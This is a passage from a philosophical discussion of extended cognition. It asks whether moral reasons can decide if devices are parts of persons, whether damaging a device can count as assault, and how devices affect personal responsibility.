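If we cannot settle whether Mari's shirt is part of her by science or intuition, perhaps we should choose the answer with the better moral consequences. Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza proposed this in 2022, writing that where metaphysics does not settle the question, "our moral preferences might guide our choice" (quoted in Cassinadri and Fasoli 2023, *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*). They prefer the extended view because, they argue, it implies that people who hand over tasks to their tools take the tools into themselves and become smarter, whereas on the embedded view these people seem to lose part of themselves and become less capable. In *Mind embedded or extended*, Lavazza also finds the extended view morally and socially more desirable, using arguments related to transhumanism, the movement to improve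 human beings through technology.

Caroline King earlier made a similar case about disability. Her example is Dana, a student who uses a graphic organizer, a chart for laying out information, to make complex decisions. King argues that if the organizer is only a tool, we have to say that Dana is doing less than her classmates, which marginalizes her, but if it is part of her mind, she is doing as much as they are.

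Guido Cassinadri replied to Farina and Lavazza in 2022 that neither view has these moral consequences without a further moral assumption. He and Marco Fasoli identify the assumption behind King's argument as the idea that people who depend on outside help are worth less than people who don't, which they call ableist. If we reject this idea, we can say that Dana relies on a chart without respecting her any less. Cassinadri and Fasoli add that everyone's independence depends on a history of support from other people and things.

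Their argument seems stronger. If a woman would be happier believing that her brother is innocent, that is not evidence that he is, even when the police have found nothing either way. The extended view also doesn't clearly have better consequences. Calling the app part of Reko would not give him back control of his days, and might make it harder for him to complain about the company that designed the app. Telakivi and colleagues report a similar doubt from other philosophers, who think that the main questions about responsibility, privacy and manipulation stay the same whichever view we take.

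Farina and Lavazza could still defend the narrower claim that moral reasons help determine what counts as part of a person, even if they have no bearing on what counts as part of a mind. Where thinking takes place is a factual question, but "person" is partly a moral term, which we use to decide who can make promises, own things and answer for crimes. The moral reasons would have to justify treating a device as we treat a person's body, though, and not just wanting disabled people to be respected more.

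### Damage to a device as assault

Carter and Palermos offer such a reason in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*. They define personal assault as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties, drawing partly on a British legal precedent about bodily injury. If the hypothesis of extended cognition is true, some of these parts are devices, and intentionally damaging one would be an assault on its owner, not just damage to her property.

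Carter and Palermos count a device as part of a person's cognitive system only if the person and the device continuously affect each other, which excludes phone numbers stored on a SIM card. In their example, two people install the same program, and malicious code that a hacker hid in it wrecks both their laptops. One laptop is new, but the other's owner has spent years adapting it to the way he works. They think only the second owner is a victim of assault.

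The law does not treat a device as part of its owner. Carter and Palermos cite *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for a feature of human anatomy. But the ruling protects privacy, which the law also protects in people's homes without treating a house as part of its owner.

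Neil Harbisson is a better example. In 2012, police officers at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull off the device he uses to hear colours. Carter and Palermos ask us to suppose that the officers had damaged it without touching his body, and that he then heard all the colours wrongly. They would seem to have done something to *him*. But the device is fixed to his skull, so even Baker could count it as part of his body, and the case only weakly supports the claim about laptops.

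Carter and Palermos reject the objection that devices, unlike real body parts, are easy to replace. They argue that once bionic limbs work as well as real ones, the same reasoning would imply that an attack in which someone loses a real arm is mere property damage. They add that a person's brain adapts to a device she uses constantly, so recovering from its loss might require something like physiotherapy. They concede that most present devices are easier to replace, since a new laptop with the old files restored works much as the old one did, and they claim only that their argument deserves serious consideration. Ruiz Rivera, in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, objects that their account of extended cognition counts too many things as parts of people's minds, a problem known as cognitive bloat.

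The hacker's intentions are a further difficulty, because he planted the same code in both laptops and knew nothing about their owners. It is strange to say that he intentionally harmed one owner's faculties but only the other's property. We can also explain why some damage is especially bad without calling it assault. Someone who steals a blind woman's guide dog does her a far greater wrong than most thieves do, and a court can take this into account even though the dog is not part of her.

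Even if a device were part of its owner, the owner would not be morally responsible for everything it did. When a man's arm jerks in a seizure and knocks over a child, the arm is part of him, but he has done nothing wrong. If an AI assistant that was part of a woman's mind sent her colleague an insulting message because of a faulty update, we could excuse her in the same way.

### More to answer for, or more to blame

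In *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, Cash (2010) doubts that individuals are the right starting point. He draws on feminist philosophers who argue that people become autonomous through their relationships, which can also undermine that autonomy. Cash thinks that cognition and responsibility belong to a whole setting of people, norms and things, and that individual responsibility is a special case derived from this. Ilari's self-control would fit this description, since it depends on both his watch and a patient coach.

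Cash's account helps to explain how people become responsible, but Ilari's responsibility may depend on many other people and still be his. Similarly, a banknote has value only because of what a whole society does, yet it belongs to the person carrying it. Swallow suggests that a group which shapes someone's character shares responsibility for what he does, and she compares this with the law on accomplices. But an accomplice is responsible for her own intentions and the help she gave, and she need not be part of the person she helped. In the same way, a group that taught someone to be cruel is responsible for its own intentions and for that teaching, and it need not be part of him.

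*Building Inner Tools* (Goldstone, 2019) argues that Clark's view of the self conflicts with a familiar kind of excuse, in which people blame their genes, their upbringing or their amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, instead of themselves. Such excuses shrink the self until hardly anything is left to blame, whereas Clark enlarges it so that it may include notebooks and friends as well as the amygdala. On his view, Otto could not say "It wasn't me, it was my notebook", any more than he could blame his own memory as if it were separate from him.

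Hanson hopes that people who see themselves as parts of larger systems will take better care of one another and of their surroundings. But they might equally feel less responsible. In experiments by Wegner and colleagues, students gave a partner much of the credit for answers the partner had contributed nothing to. A driver who thinks of herself as one part of the system that hit a pedestrian may likewise feel only partly responsible.

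Whether a person is responsible for what she does with a device does not depend on whether the device is part of her. Suppose Otto keeps a friend waiting because the address in his notebook is wrong. If he copied it carelessly, he is to blame, whether the notebook is a tool or a part of him. If a stranger altered it overnight and Otto had no reason to suspect this, he is not to blame, whether we say the stranger misled him or tampered with his memory. If rain blurred the ink, it depends on whether he should have kept the notebook dry or noticed that the address was hard to read. In each case, whether he is to blame depends on what he could have known and done.

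Devices change what people can know and do, so they can make their owners responsible for more. Before Ilari had his watch, his coach was right to excuse his outbursts. Suppose he now leaves it in his locker because the strap itches, and hits a teammate during an attack. He may have been unable to stop himself by then, but his coach can fairly blame him for not wearing the watch when he could have. We would say the same of a short-sighted driver who left her glasses at home.
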